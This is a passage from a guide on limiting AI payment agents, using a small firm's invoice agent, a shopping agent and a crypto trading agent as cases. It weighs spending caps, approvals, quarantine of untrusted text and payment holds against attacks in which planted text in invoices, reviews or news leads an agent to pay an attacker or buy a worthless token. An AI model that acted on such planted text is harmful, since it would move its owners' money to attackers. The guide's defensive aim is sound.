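| Approval for every payment | $188 | $960 | $1,148 |

With selective approval, the average successful attack costs $8,250, which is the $6,000 that nobody reviews plus a quarter of the remaining $9,000. One-twentieth of $8,250 is about $413.

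The difference between $750 for the cap alone and $677 for selective approval is too small to decide between them, because Larkfield invented the attack rate. With two attacks a year, the totals would be $1,500 and $1,089. Larkfield may also prefer selective approval because it could absorb a $6,000 loss more easily than a $15,000 one. Approving every payment is hard to justify on these figures unless the manager also catches many of the agent's ordinary mistakes, which the table doesn't include.

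The figures probably overstate the loss in both set-ups with approvals. If the manager catches one bad request, she can stop the agent before the next payment. A careful attacker who knows the rules would avoid payments that need her approval and take only the $6,000.

### What quarantine and a delay change

Quarantine doesn't change the first of these tables, since the worst case doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed. It does change the second.

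If quarantine lowers the attack success rate from one in twenty to one in a hundred, the expected loss falls to $150 a year with the daily cap and to about $83 with selective approval. Selective approval would then save only $67 a year compared with the cap, but the reviews would still cost $264. Larkfield would have to justify the reviews by the lower worst-case loss, or by the mistakes and invented invoices they catch that quarantine can't.

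If Larkfield combines quarantine with the locked payee list described earlier, the main remaining danger is that the agent pays genuine suppliers twice or too much.

A more reversible payment method reduces the worst case only if Larkfield is certain to get the money back. The calculation can therefore include Larkfield's own hold, but not a bank's attempt to reverse a transfer. A 24-hour hold lowers the worst case under the daily cap to $10,000 and the unattended loss under selective approval from $6,000 to $4,000. Without a cap, the hold does not reduce the loss, because the attacker can request the full $80,000 in the first hour and the bank will send it a day later.

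A hold of 72 working hours would reduce the unattended loss to zero in every set-up. If the hold made a tenth of the small invoices overdue, late fees would come to about $390 a year, more than the $300 it would save on average under selective approval, so Larkfield would be paying mainly for protection against one bad week.

### The case for more autonomy

An agent that pays without waiting can save money. If Larkfield's suppliers offered a 1% discount for payment within ten days, paying every bill in time would save $5,760 a year, far more than any of the expected losses with a cap. A three-day hold would still leave time to earn most of these discounts, but a manager who went away for two weeks without a deputy would miss many of them.

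Agents may also make fewer clerical errors. Software that copies an amount from a purchase order doesn't swap two digits, as a tired clerk might. But the language model can choose the wrong purchase order or mistake a partial delivery for a complete one. Larkfield could compare the two by having the agent and a clerk each process last year's 480 invoices, without sending any money, and counting the wrong amounts and duplicates.

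Fewer approval requests could also improve the manager's decisions on the requests she still receives. Forged invoices can fool her too. OpenAI, which sells AI models, expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering (manipulation through lies and pressure) better than a human employee. It adds that using such a model may not always be feasible or affordable.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points to the opposite risk, that an agent with less oversight has more room to misread what its user wants. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats the choice as a trade-off between the gains from automation and the cost of making it trustworthy. Gong argues that the economic value comes from increasing the number of actions people can safely delegate, which is a better goal than maximizing an agent's freedom.

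OpenAI's practical guide to building agents recommends human oversight of payments until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. But good performance on ordinary invoices is weak evidence that the agent will resist an attack. If the agent pays 480 invoices correctly in a year, Larkfield can conclude that its rate of ordinary errors is probably below about 0.6%. If none of those invoices contained planted text, Larkfield has no evidence from that year of how the agent would react to it.

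Larkfield should therefore increase the agent's freedom only after tests that include attacks, and in steps whose added risk it can state in dollars. Raising the unattended allowance from $2,000 to $3,000 a day would increase the unattended worst case from $6,000 to $9,000. The manager can then decide whether paying the small bills faster is worth another $3,000 at risk. The national agencies also recommend increasing access gradually and reducing it when tests or incidents reveal a problem.

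### A consumer's shopping agent

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find running shoes for no more than $120. She can't give it a list of approved sellers, because she wants it to find shops she doesn't know. Much of what it reads, including product descriptions and reviews, comes from people who want to influence the purchase.

Her best protection is a single-use card with a $120 limit that includes delivery. The agent should pay only by card, so that she can dispute the charge if the shoes never arrive. It should stop if a seller asks for a bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

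The $120 limit protects her only if the agent can't reach her other cards. If her browser is logged in to an online marketplace with a saved credit card, the worst-case loss could be that card's whole credit limit. OpenAI offers a logged-out mode in its Atlas browser for tasks that don't require an account. When an account is necessary, a narrow request is safer than a broad one. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, has contrasted asking an agent to add ingredients to a shopping basket with asking it to review someone's emails and do whatever they require.

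The user should also approve the purchase, since one click for a pair of shoes is little trouble. In Chrome, the agent tries to pause before it completes a purchase and may ask the user to take over the last step. Parker describes this as one of several checks whose accuracy Google is still improving, so the card limit has to hold even if the pause fails. Browser controls also may not work as users expect. In one informal test of an early version of Atlas in October 2025, Willison found that its "watch mode" for sensitive sites didn't seem to start on a banking site.

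For repeated purchases such as weekly groceries, the user can approve one shop and a budget of $150 per calendar week instead of confirming each order. If she checks her statement only every 31 days, the agent could spend six weekly budgets, or $900, before she notices a problem. Checking it every week would reduce the worst case to $300.

### A cryptocurrency trading agent

A crypto trading agent has fewer protections available. Its owner usually can't reverse a transaction. The market never closes, so she may be asleep when an approval request arrives, and the price may change before she answers. Gong notes that software can use a crypto wallet without the identity checks and account opening that conventional finance requires. This makes experiments easy, but it can also leave the owner without a bank or broker that enforces its own limits.

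Suppose she has $50,000 in cryptocurrency. She should put only what she can afford to lose in the agent's wallet, say $10,000, and keep the key to the rest where the agent can't use it. In the worst case, she loses the whole $10,000. The budget for trading losses described earlier can limit the losses from many bad trades, but it can't stop the tokens the agent already holds from losing their value. As with Larkfield's prepaid balance, the $10,000 limit holds only if she checks the trades before she refills the wallet.

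She can't list everyone who might be on the other side of a trade, but she can set the wallet to allow withdrawals only to an address she controls and to permit only certain exchange programs and tokens. The list of tokens should exclude any that few people trade. Otherwise an attacker could make the agent buy a nearly worthless token from him at a high price, and profit without receiving a direct transfer.

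Quarantine helps if the agent reads news or social media. A separate model can reduce each article to one of a few labels, such as "no relevant news" or "possible security problem". The agent should be able to stop trading because of a warning label, but a label alone shouldn't be enough to start a purchase. An attacker could still use false warnings to keep the agent out of the market, which could make the owner miss gains but wouldn't empty the wallet.

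The owner should approve any change to the permitted tokens, programs or withdrawal addresses. Such changes are rare enough that she can check each one without holding up ordinary trades.

### An order of decisions

Larkfield can make its choices in the following order. Approval comes near the end because the manager has to repeat it every month, whereas she can set most of the other limits once and check them occasionally.

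1. **Choose an acceptable loss.** Suppose Larkfield decides that it could survive losing $10,000 in one incident.
2. **Calculate the current worst case.** Without limits it is $80,000, so the agent shouldn't start work yet.
3. **Set a cap outside the agent.** A $5,000 daily cap would still allow a loss of $15,000. A $3,000 cap reduces this to $9,000. The agent could pay the eight large invoices on eight days and the 32 small ones on another eight, so an ordinary month's bills would still fit if their due dates allowed it.
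4. **Remove tools and lock records.** The agent doesn't need to edit bank details, create purchase orders or change its own cap.
5. **Choose the payment method and any delay.** New or changed accounts are the best candidates for a hold.
6. **List the remaining sources and quarantine them.** If the agent doesn't need a source, removing it is cheaper than building a quarantine for it.
7. **Add approvals.** The manager should review payments that software can't check against reliable records, such as the first payment to a new supplier.
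8. **Test the whole system.** This includes planted invoices and a practice shutdown. If stopping the agent takes 72 hours instead of 48, Larkfield has to repeat the calculation from step 2.

Larkfield should also repeat the calculation whenever the agent gains a tool, a source or a new account.

### When the agent should only prepare payments

Sometimes the agent should do everything except pay. It reads the invoices, finds the matching orders and drafts the payment, and a person sends the money with a login the agent has never had. This resembles approving every payment, but an attacker who takes control of the agent can't get around the approval, because the agent doesn't have that login.

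Larkfield should restrict its agent to drafts if any of these conditions applies:

- The bank offers only a full login, with no separate permissions or enforceable cap, and the account holds more than Larkfield can afford to lose.
- The only source for a payee's account number is a document that outsiders can write or the agent can change.
- The payment is irreversible and the decision to make it depends on free text, such as a letter that asks for an urgent settlement.
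- Nobody will check the payments within the time that Larkfield assumed in its calculation, for instance during a holiday closure.
- Larkfield has changed the model, tools or instructions and hasn't yet repeated its attack tests.

Some of these conditions apply only to certain payments. Larkfield could let the agent pay known suppliers and draft payments to new ones, as long as the limit on payments to known suppliers holds even if the agent sorts a payment into the wrong group.

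The person who sends the drafts also needs time to check them. If the manager opens 40 drafts on Friday afternoon and sends them all in two minutes, the agent has almost as much freedom as if it could pay by itself. In that case Larkfield should keep the $5,000 daily cap on her login too.
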